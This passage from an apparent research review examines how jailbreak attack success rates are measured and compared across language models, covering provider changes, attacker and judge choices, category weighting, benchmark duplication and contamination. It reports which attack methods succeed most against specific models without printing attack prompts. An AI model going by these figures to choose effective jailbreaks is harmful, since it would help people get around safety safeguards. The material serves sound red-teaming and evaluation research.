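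Providers also make unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, but a lasting jump suggests that the provider has changed something. The researchers found 37 such jumps, a little under one per endpoint per year, and 34 of them were in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier jumps, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly.

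The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and nobody measured whether any of the 37 changes affected refusals. Still, the changes suggest that open weights make a result much easier to reproduce for someone who runs the downloaded weights than for someone who rents the model from a host.

It is less clear how much OpenAI's dated snapshots change. OpenAI used to attach a code to each response, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt each time, and found between 37 and 223 different codes per name, even for dated snapshots. They conclude that evaluators cannot use the codes to tell which system they tested. That conclusion is fair, but the variety of codes is poor evidence that the models themselves kept changing. Chauvin and colleagues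 monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025 and detected no changes, so many of the codes may reflect differences between servers that hardly affect the answers.

Hosted models can also become unavailable during a study. Maple and colleagues selected ten systems for the MLCommons benchmark, all from one host, Together AI. The host changed its offering shortly afterwards, and two systems never completed the evaluation. That left five large systems and only three smaller ones, too few for Maple and colleagues to be confident in their finding that attacks affect smaller systems more. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later redeployed them.

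Once a provider permanently retires a model, nobody can run newer attacks on it. If the model's jailbreak success rate was measured with a weak attack, it can't be updated, and later models tested with stronger attacks will look worse by comparison. Evaluators can avoid this with open-weight models by keeping a copy of the weights.

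## How success rates change from one model generation to the next

Evaluators can compare a model with its successor by attacking both with the same requests while both are available. Franco compared three Anthropic models this way in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, and the newest, Fable 5.1, had the highest attack success rate (ASR). Two studies of mostly older models found that the newer models they tested were generally harder to jailbreak. Both results may be right, because the studies covered different years and used different attack methods.

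### Three Anthropic models

Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round and Fable 5.1 in another some months later. All three faced the same 7,826 harmful requests and the same five judges, at least four of whom had to confirm a jailbreak. These are the success rates per attempt:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
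| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Repeated rewriting (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Static transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Only tree search and persuasion were run on every request for every model. The repeated-rewriting attack was run on different parts of the request list for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco dropped it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

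From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the pooled attack success rate (ASR) fell by about half. Both models faced the same attacker model, so the comparison is matched. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the ASR tripled. Franco made 15,652 attempts on each model with the two shared attacks, so chance would rarely produce a gap much larger than half a percentage point.

The differences between models depend heavily on the attack, which the pooled rates don't show. Fable 5.1 had 380 more jailbreaks than Opus 4.8, and 362 of those came from persuasion. Under tree search, the two models had nearly the same success rate. Fable 5.1 was jailbroken more often than Fable 5 under both attacks, but the difference was much larger under persuasion, which succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1.

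### Refusing more often or resisting better

A model can do well on a jailbreak test by not replying. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts in the two shared attacks, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. No judge can find harm in an empty response, so Franco also calculated how often the attacks succeeded among the attempts that drew an answer. The two rates are related like this:

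ASR = share of attempts answered × success rate among answered attempts

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under tree search, most of the differences between the models disappear. Dividing the ASRs by the rates in this table gives the share of tree-search attempts that each model answered, which was about 84% for Opus 4.8, 52% for Fable 5 and 73% for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 had answered as often as Opus 4.8, and 9.74% of its answers had still been harmful, its ASR would have been about 8.2% instead of 5.0%, so nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.8 came from answering less often. The same calculation suggests that about two thirds of the rise in ASR from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 under tree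 search came from Fable 5.1 answering more often.

Persuasion, by contrast, still succeeded almost 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5 when only answered attempts are counted. Franco therefore regards the persuasion result as a real loss of robustness and the tree-search result as mostly a difference in refusal rates.

Like the attack success rate (ASR), the success rate among answered attempts isn't a pure measure of the model, because each model answered a different selection of prompts. Suppose a model would give a harmful answer to 10 of 100 attack prompts. If a filter blocks 50 of the prompts at random, the ASR falls to about 5%, while the success rate among answered prompts stays at about 10%. If a better filter blocks 50 prompts, including 9 of the 10 that would have succeeded, the ASR falls to 1% and the rate among answered prompts to 2%, although the model is the same. Comparing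 the three models only on prompts that all of them answered would reduce this problem.

The ASR over all attempts is the better measure for a company that wants to know how often attackers will get harmful content from the system, since a blocked prompt does no harm. The rate among answered attempts is more useful for guessing what would happen if the developer blocked less.

Anthropic has changed what it blocks more than once. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had a new classifier that stops one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. A month later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did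 at launch.

Franco interprets the empty responses as the models declining to engage. Some may instead have come from filters like these. If so, Fable 5's ASR depends partly on the month of the test, and some of the change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did not come from the models' training.

### Changing the judges' threshold

Because Franco kept every judge's verdict, it was easy to recalculate the pooled rates with a stricter or looser rule than four votes out of five:

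| Votes needed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest jailbreak success rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate under the two loosest rules, and Fable 5.1 has the highest under the others. Under the two loosest rules, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 differ by only 0.48 and 0.16 percentage points, which could be due to chance, so those two results are safer to treat as ties.

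Under the loosest rule, which requires only one judge's vote, the judges also affect the result very little. They saw only responses that an automated scorer had already flagged during the attack, and at least one judge agreed with the scorer on nearly all of them. The one-vote rates are therefore close to the scorer's own. Franco used a different scorer for tree search on Fable 5.1, so the three models were not held to quite the same standard in the tree-search column.

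The new scorer seems to have been stricter. Four or more judges confirmed 94% of its flags, compared with 54% of the flags for tree search on Opus 4.8. A stricter scorer probably misses more real jailbreaks, and the judges can't correct those misses because they review only what it flags. If so, the tree-search ASR for Fable 5.1 is too low, and the model is less robust than it looks.

Under the strictest rule, Fable 5.1's attack success rate (ASR) is three times Opus 4.8's. The judges disagreed more about Opus 4.8, so more of its jailbreaks were borderline cases. The change of scorer may explain some of this difference but not all of it, because the difference also appears in the persuasion attacks, where every model had the same scorer. There, the judges confirmed 72% of the flagged responses from Fable 5.1 and 55% of those from Opus 4.8.

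### A new attacker for the new model

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the attacker model changed between rounds. In the first round, Franco used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed. For Fable 5.1, Franco switched to a similar version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, because the old attacker was no longer the strongest available.

Franco gives three reasons to think that a stronger attacker can't explain the whole rise. First, a stronger attacker should help about equally with every attack, but the gap between the two Fable models is very large under persuasion and, among answered attempts, "exactly zero" under tree search. Second, a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer, yet the tree-search ASR on child-safety requests nearly halved. Third, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

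None of these is very strong. Under tree search, Franco's rates among answered attempts are 9.74% and 12.07%, and with thousands of answers from each model, this difference is too large to put down to chance. There is also little reason to expect a better attacker to help equally with every attack. Persuasion relies on a single prompt, so the quality of the writing matters a great deal, while tree search can make up for a weak prompt by trying others. The child-safety result suggests that Anthropic improved the model in that area, but a stronger attacker could still have raised the rates elsewhere. Models of similar size from one family can also differ a lot in ability if they are some generations apart.

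Franco concludes that the direction of the change is defensible but its size is uncertain. The eighteenfold rise under persuasion seems too large to come only from the newer attacker writing better, so Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5. Franco never ran the newer attacker on Fable 5, so nobody can say how much easier. Anthropic's own safety tests don't show a clear improvement either. Anthropic describes the results for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, as "mixed" compared with those for Mythos 5.

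The drop in success rate from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 has none of these problems, because both models were tested against the same attacker in the same round. It is the better supported of the two changes, even if much of it came from Fable 5 answering fewer prompts.

### Longer comparisons of older models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that attack success rates generally fell as the models got newer, most clearly within a single family. They applied 11 published attack methods to 60 harmful questions and tried the resulting 660 attacks on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. They counted an attack as a success only if the response reflected an understanding of the harmful question and answered it completely.

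Huang and colleagues prepared the attacks in a way that favours newer models. Where a method needed a model to practise on or to help write the prompts, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini. They then sent the same attacks to all 12 targets, so nobody searched for the weaknesses of the later models. Developers of later models may also have trained them to refuse attacks that were already public.

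There is also a bias in the other direction. Huang and colleagues noticed that small models sometimes had lower ASRs than large ones because the small models couldn't follow complicated attack instructions and produced nonsense. If the older models were also less capable, some of them will have looked more robust than they were, and robustness may have improved more than the measurements show. It isn't clear which bias is bigger.

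In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested more attacks and gave more detail about how the results vary. They used AI agents to turn 30 attacks from published papers into working code, then ran every attack on ten models, with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. To check the code, they repeated one published experiment for each attack. The ASRs they measured averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, although results for individual attacks differed by up to 20 points. These differences matter less for comparing models, because they ran the same code on every model.

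Fang and colleagues tested several OpenAI models in this way. GPT-3.5-Turbo had an average ASR of 78.8% and GPT-4o had 74.5%, so there was little improvement between them. For GPT-5.1 the average was 29.5%. An average over 30 attacks can hide a lot, as the range of results shows:

| Model | Average ASR | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
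| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

GPT-5.1 is far more robust than GPT-3.5-Turbo when judged by the average attack, but barely more robust when judged by the most successful one. An attacker who picks a published method at random will usually fail against GPT-5.1, but one who knows which method to pick will nearly always succeed. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, resisted half of the attacks completely but failed badly against two others.

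OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B in 2025, yet one model's average ASR is three times the other's, so release dates don't explain the difference. That ratio is larger than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Fang and colleagues suggest that a commercial assistant has to handle code and other structured requests reliably, which gives attackers more ways to disguise a harmful request, and that a developer is freer to make a research model more cautious.

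The choice of attacks probably exaggerates the improvement after GPT-4o. For each attack, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the most recent GPT model in the original paper's main results. That model was GPT-4 or GPT-4o for 28 of the 30 attacks. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, so these attacks had in effect been selected for working on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not for working on GPT-5.1.

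### Why the studies disagree

The time between model releases explains part of the disagreement. The OpenAI models that Fang and colleagues compared span several years, and the average ASR fell by 45 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5, and the ASR rose by 5.5 percentage points. A long decline can include increases of that size, which a study that samples about one model a year will usually miss. When rates are below 10%, a fairly small change in what a model agrees to discuss can also double or triple them.

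Testing only with static attacks can hide a regression. In Franco's study, the static transformations almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, so a test made up only of these would be unlikely to show that a later model was easier to persuade. But static attacks do not fully explain the fall in success rates between generations. Fang and colleagues also ran six attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's replies. These had an average ASR of 71.5% on GPT-4 and 26.8% on GPT-5.1. If newer models had merely learned to recognise old prompts, the success rate of attacks that write new ones should not have fallen so much.

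The regression in Franco's study didn't depend on adaptive attacks either. It was largest under persuasion, which makes a single attempt and gets no feedback. It may matter more that Franco had a recent model write new prompts for every target, while Fang and colleagues kept to the settings of the original papers and Huang and colleagues reused attacks prepared with two older models. Together, the three studies are good evidence that published attacks work less well on newer models, but much weaker evidence about attackers whose tools improve along with the models.

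The studies also tested models from different companies. Huang and colleagues used only Meta and OpenAI models, and Franco used only Anthropic models. OpenAI's models could have become steadily more robust while the robustness of Anthropic's rose and fell.

### DeepSeek's successive releases

Models that improve on ordinary harmful requests don't always improve against jailbreaks. In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation of V4 Pro 0813, a later release of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the new release was safer than the previous version but that its protections were still fragile when testers tried to get around them. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, though Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the company could not change or veto the findings and that payment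 did not depend on them.

A new release can also keep its predecessor's weaknesses. *Security Stress Test* reports that FAR.AI found a known weakness of an earlier DeepSeek model in its successor. Someone who compared only how often each version refused plain requests could easily miss this.

### What public trackers show in late 2026

Several organisations now test new models as they come out and publish the results in one place. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has measured 54 models on how well they resist jailbreaks that ask for help with chemical or biological weapons. The test includes both single prompts and longer conversations, and Gray Swan keeps its contents private so that they stay out of training data. These are the chances that one attempt succeeds against three models released in November 2026:

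| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier OpenAI figures, so the ASRs of 29.5% for GPT-5.1 and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra don't establish a decline between generations. Gray Swan tests only requests about weapons, a subject developers treat with particular care, and it uses different attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol belong to the same generation, so comparing them doesn't show a change between generations either.

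A tracker is better than a one-off study for following a developer's models over time, because it can give each new release the same test. But if its attacks get old, it can make newer models look more robust than they are. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, in which people try to break the models available at the time. A model released after a competition is then tested on attacks developed against its predecessors, much as the newer models in JailMeter were. Adding new attacks avoids this, but then the old results are no longer comparable unless someone retests the older models.

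The competitions compare many models at one time. In Gray Swan's competition from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so someone who keeps trying could succeed many times even at a rate of 0.3%.

That is a 38-fold difference between models available in the same two weeks. FAR.AI found something similar in July, when it tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attempts, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. With gaps this large, an average over "current models" can rise or fall just because it includes different companies'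 models.

FAR.AI's test concentrated on subjects for which Anthropic gives Fable extra safeguards, while Franco's requests covered many others. This difference may explain why Fable 5 did well in FAR.AI's test even though Franco got 393 jailbreaks from it by tree search.

Open-weight models vary just as widely. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports on a ranking that Arena, a company best known for letting users vote on chatbots, published in December. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models working as agents that could use tools. The models helped in about 15% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Arena did not press the models after a refusal, so these figures are closer to baseline rates than to jailbreak success rates.

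On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. One of the index's five tests uses common jailbreak techniques. Unlike an ASR, the score could improve from one model to the next because the newer model answers more harmless questions, even if its resistance to attack hasn't changed.

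For this index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters, and runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This reflects what an attacker would face in each case, but an open model can therefore score worse than a closed one even if its training was just as good.

Including harmless requests helps with the problem Fable 5 raised. A model that returns nothing to 44% of attack prompts may be good at recognising attacks, or it may also block many innocent questions. Franco's test does not show which, because it contained only harmful requests.

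## How the choice of target behaviours changes the rate

A model may refuse almost every request for malware but often comply with requests for help with fraud. An overall attack success rate (ASR) averages over such differences, so it depends on how many requests of each kind the evaluators put in the target set. Two evaluators who run the same attacks on the same two models can disagree about which model is more robust, just because they chose different requests.

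### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose evaluators divide a target set into categories. Let w_c be the share of requests in category c, and r_c the ASR in that category. If every request gets the same number of attempts, then

overall ASR = sum of (w_c × r_c) over all categories.

The evaluators choose the shares. The category rates depend on the tested system, the attack and the judge.

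Franco's results in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* show how much the category shares matter. These are the success rates per attempt by category, pooled over the two attacks used on all three Anthropic models. The shares and some of the rates are calculated from Franco's counts.

| Category | Share of set | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
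| Ethical and social | 12.6% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy | 6.4% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Physical safety | 11.2% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Criminal and economic | 13.0% | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.3% | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Information and politics | 6.8% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Sexual, violent and cultural content | 6.9% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Intellectual property | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
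| Advice and decisions | 20.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 9.5% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

With these shares, Fable 5.1 has a higher overall ASR than Opus 4.8. Other shares can reverse that order. Franco didn't test the two sets below, but the formula gives the rates that the models would have had on them:

| Hypothetical target set | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cybersecurity, half child safety | 10.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
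| Half ethical and social, half criminal and economic | 6.8% | 3.1% | 13.1% |

Opus 4.8 is jailbroken three times as often as Fable 5.1 on the first set, but about half as often on the second.

Only a fairly specialised target set would reverse the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity and child safety make up about 19% of Franco's requests, and they would have to make up about 40% before Fable 5.1 looked more robust than Opus 4.8. Giving all ten categories equal weight changes little, with rates of 5.6% for Opus 4.8, 2.5% for Fable 5 and 7.3% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's lead is even more secure, since it has the lowest rate on both hypothetical sets. Franco writes that Fable 5 did best in every category except child safety, but Franco's counts also put Opus 4.8 slightly ahead on information and politics, with 37 jailbreaks to Fable 5's 41. A difference that small could easily be chance.

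Success rates also vary within categories. Franco split the ten categories into 55 subcategories of 28 to 599 requests each. Fable 5.1's rate on advice and decisions was 9.5%, but on psychological manipulation, one of the subcategories, it was 45.6%. Fable 5, the most robust model overall, had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Attackers got exploit code or similar help from Opus 4.8 in 21.9% of attempts and never from either Fable model.

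The pooled rates also give equal weight to two very different attacks. On child safety, tree search succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.1 (18.6% vs. 5.5%), but persuasion succeeded less often (2.9% vs. 4.6%). An evaluator who used only persuasion would have ranked Fable 5.1 as the more vulnerable model in this category.

### Which weights to use

Franco's shares reflect which harms people have documented, while MLCommons gives each hazard the same number of requests. With either choice, the success rate doesn't measure how often a company's users will get a harmful answer, because people ask for some things far more often than others.

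Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and propose weighting each category by how common it is in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category.

They apply the formula to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, taking each category's share of queries from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, so it failed to refuse the hateful or toxic requests about twice as often. These were also almost three times as common. The formula therefore gives about 1 harmful answer on self-harm and 7 on hate per 100,000 queries.

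These weights suit a company that wants to know what ordinary use will produce. They work poorly for judging whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon, because such requests are so rare that they would hardly affect the total. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark requests in the same category, which may be false if the benchmark requests are blunter.

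### Target sets that rank models differently

Researchers often report an average over several public sets, which treats the sets as measurements of the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the scores of 134 models on eight benchmarks. They found that accounting for the scores took more than one underlying quantity, and that three were enough.

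Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so an unweighted average of all eight sets counts much the same behaviour twice. AdvBench belonged to a different group, with a set of health-related requests. Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless requests, so high scores on both sets partly reflect broad refusal.

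These groups may reflect differences in the judges as well as in the requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each benchmark with the judge its creators prescribed. They used phrase matching for AdvBench and the health set, and language models for every benchmark in HarmBench's group. If phrase matching makes characteristic mistakes, the two sets that rely on it will look related even if their requests have little in common.

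The choice of set can also decide whether a change to a model seems to make it safer or less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a version of Llama-8B that researchers trained further on school mathematics problems. By the end of this training, the model gave harmful responses well below its original rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on part of another set, BeaverTails.

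Safety benchmarks for AI agents can disagree almost completely about how models rank. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports how twelve models ranked on four such benchmarks. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.10, whereas identical rankings score 1 and four random rankings average 0.25. The four benchmarks cover different dangers, including deliberate misuse and hidden instructions planted by a third party, so there was no strong reason to expect their rankings to agree. But the result is a good argument against calling a model "safest" based on only one of them.

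### Plain and attacked requests

Maple and colleagues call the drop in safe responses under attack the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses to attacked requests.

A positive gap means that the attacks made the systems less safe. These are the results for the eight systems together:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked | Gap (points) |
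|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
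| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The baseline rates range from 1.56% to 20.31%, but the attacked rates all lie between 14.78% and 22.66%. The gap is therefore largest where the baseline is lowest. Maple and colleagues explain that systems reliably refuse plain requests about violence, which leaves more refusals for an attack to overcome. They add that the rate for a hazard with a high baseline has less room to rise.

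Having fewer safe responses to begin with can't explain much of the pattern, though. The share of responses that were safe before an attack falls from about 98% for violent crimes to 80% for sexual content. If the attacks had made the same fraction of those responses unsafe in both categories, the gap would have shrunk only from 15 points to about 12.

An attack can also turn an unsafe response into a safe one. Let b be the baseline rate, u the share of safe responses that become unsafe under attack, and d the share of unsafe responses that become safe. Then

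Resilience Gap = (1 − b) × u − b × d.

Suppose u is 15% and d is 70% for both hazards. These invented values give a gap of 13.7 points for violent crimes and −2.3 points for sexual content, close to the real figures. So the attacks may have affected the two hazards in much the same way, even though one gap is large and the other negative.

An attack could make a response safer if the system notices the jailbreak and refuses a request it might have answered when asked plainly, or if it fails to understand a disguised request and replies with nonsense. The judge might also miss the harm in a disguised answer and rate it as safer. Maple and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations from their results.

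The baseline figures rest on few responses. Each hazard has 192, from 24 plain requests to each of eight systems. The rate for violent crimes comes from three unsafe responses, and the rate for sexual content from 39. If the judge had marked five of those 39 as safe, the negative gap would have disappeared.

### How requests get into a set

For the MLCommons test, Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of 12 systems had answered unsafely, then ranked these by how many systems had answered safely. From the top 75 for each hazard, two reviewers chose 24, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite as jailbreaks. The unsafe answers were meant to show that a request could draw out something harmful, while the many safe answers left refusals for the jailbreaks to overcome.

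This screening affects the baseline. Every chosen request had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 systems, or 16.7%, yet the baseline rate in the test was 11.08% overall and only 1.56% for violent crimes. The tested systems may have been safer than the ones used for screening. Some drop was likely even if they were not, because some requests will have passed the screening through chance or a judge's mistake that did not recur.

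Keeping only the prompts that drew harmful responses can raise a rate sharply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports a test of seven models on 6,000 prompts. About 3.7% of the responses were harmful, and they all came from 509 of the prompts. On those 509 prompts alone, the rate for the same seven models would be about 43%. The choice of models used to select prompts also matters, because only 18 prompts drew a harmful response from all seven. If evaluators test several models on prompts chosen because one of those models failed on them, that model will usually look worse than it should.

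Difficulty also affects how far apart two models appear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a formula from educational testing for the chance that a model responds safely to a request:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's general level of safety, b is the difficulty of the request, and a is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. If a = 1, two hypothetical models with θ = 0 and θ = 1 would fail 1.8% and 0.7% of the time on easy requests (b = −4), and 50% and 27% of the time on harder ones (b = 0). An evaluator who used only the easy requests might conclude that the models were equally safe.

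The MLCommons requests are a reasonable choice for comparing systems and for measuring how much attacks raise the rate of unsafe answers, because every system faces the same requests and most are neither impossible nor trivial for an attacker. They are less useful for describing a hazard as a whole, because the screening removed any request that fewer than two systems had answered unsafely, and these may include some of the most dangerous ones. The reviewers also skipped long and complicated requests.

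They also can't show that systems are better protected against violent crime than against sexual content. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of claim to giving students a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If the requests for each hazard were a sample of what users ask, comparing hazards would show how often the system misbehaves on each kind of request in practice, and the two groups of requests wouldn't need to be equally difficult.

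### Requests that are not harmful

Some target sets include requests that a safe model should answer. Chouldechova and colleagues audited a set of 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 kinds of violation, based on the usage policies of five large companies. Even without an attack, the reported success rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. For some kinds of violation, the rates reached 80% to 94%.

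The auditors then read the requests. The "adult content" category included one for tips on using adult dating apps and another for an explanation of how paid subscriptions on adult websites work. Answering either would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

They compared each of the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. A helpful answer would clearly have broken the policy for one request, which asked about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving it enough detail to do so. Llama 3 responded to one of the acceptable requests, for help with social media posts, only by asking for more information.

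Chu and colleagues reported that attacks on this category succeeded over 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. The auditors call that conclusion misleading. The seven borderline cases are open to some disagreement, because the policy also forbade "facilitating" political campaigning and a strict reader could count general advice as a violation. Even on that reading, only eight of the ten requests would be valid.

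Harmless requests also make real improvements harder to see. If a share h of the set is harmless and the model answers all of it, and if r is the success rate on the rest, then

measured ASR = h + (1 − h) × r.

If 20% of the requests in a target set are harmless and the model answers all of them, halving r, the success rate on the harmful requests, from 10% to 5% lowers the measured ASR only from 28% to 24%. Training the model to refuse harmless questions about politics can lower the ASR more without making the model any safer. A high baseline rate is a reason to read the requests before concluding that the model is dangerous.

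### Near-duplicates

Some sets contain many versions of the same request. Andy Zou and colleagues made AdvBench by writing 50 harmful requests by hand and having a language model produce the rest (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023). In each round they showed the model five of their examples and asked for ten more. The results are unsurprisingly repetitive. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) points out that 24 of the 520 requests are slight variations on how to build a bomb, while none focus on making biological weapons.

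In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition within target sets by converting each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-identical partner (a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1). At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its requests counted as duplicates at that threshold.

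Duplicate requests change the weights by accident. If a model consistently refuses or consistently agrees to explain bombs, that one behaviour counts 24 times. Duplicates also make the rate less certain than it looks. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group with a similarity above 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. For an ASR of 10%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points with 520 independent requests and 4.1 with 207. If a model treats near-duplicates alike, the larger margin is more accurate but still too small, because some groups are much bigger than others.

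Requests with similar wording don't always describe the same behaviour, so a strict filter may remove some worth keeping. Still, a researcher who draws a small random sample from AdvBench to save money will probably get several versions of one request.

### Public requests and training data

Developers can train a model on any published harmful request, and doing so is often sensible. *Chain of Risk* (2026), for example, describes a method for making reasoning models safer. It drew on a pool of 41,000 prompts from seven public sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and kept AdvBench and three other sets for testing. Comparing a model built this way with others on HarmBench would mean testing it on familiar material.

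Keeping one public set out of training may not be enough, because the sets overlap. Golchin and Wetter found that 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests came directly from AdvBench.

Training on the test requests could also distort the Resilience Gap. MLCommons took its plain requests from a public practice set but keeps the attacked versions private. If a developer trained a model to refuse the plain requests, the model's baseline rate would fall. Unless its rate under attack fell as much, the gap would widen, and the extra safety training would make the model appear less resilient.

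#### Rates on new and reworded requests

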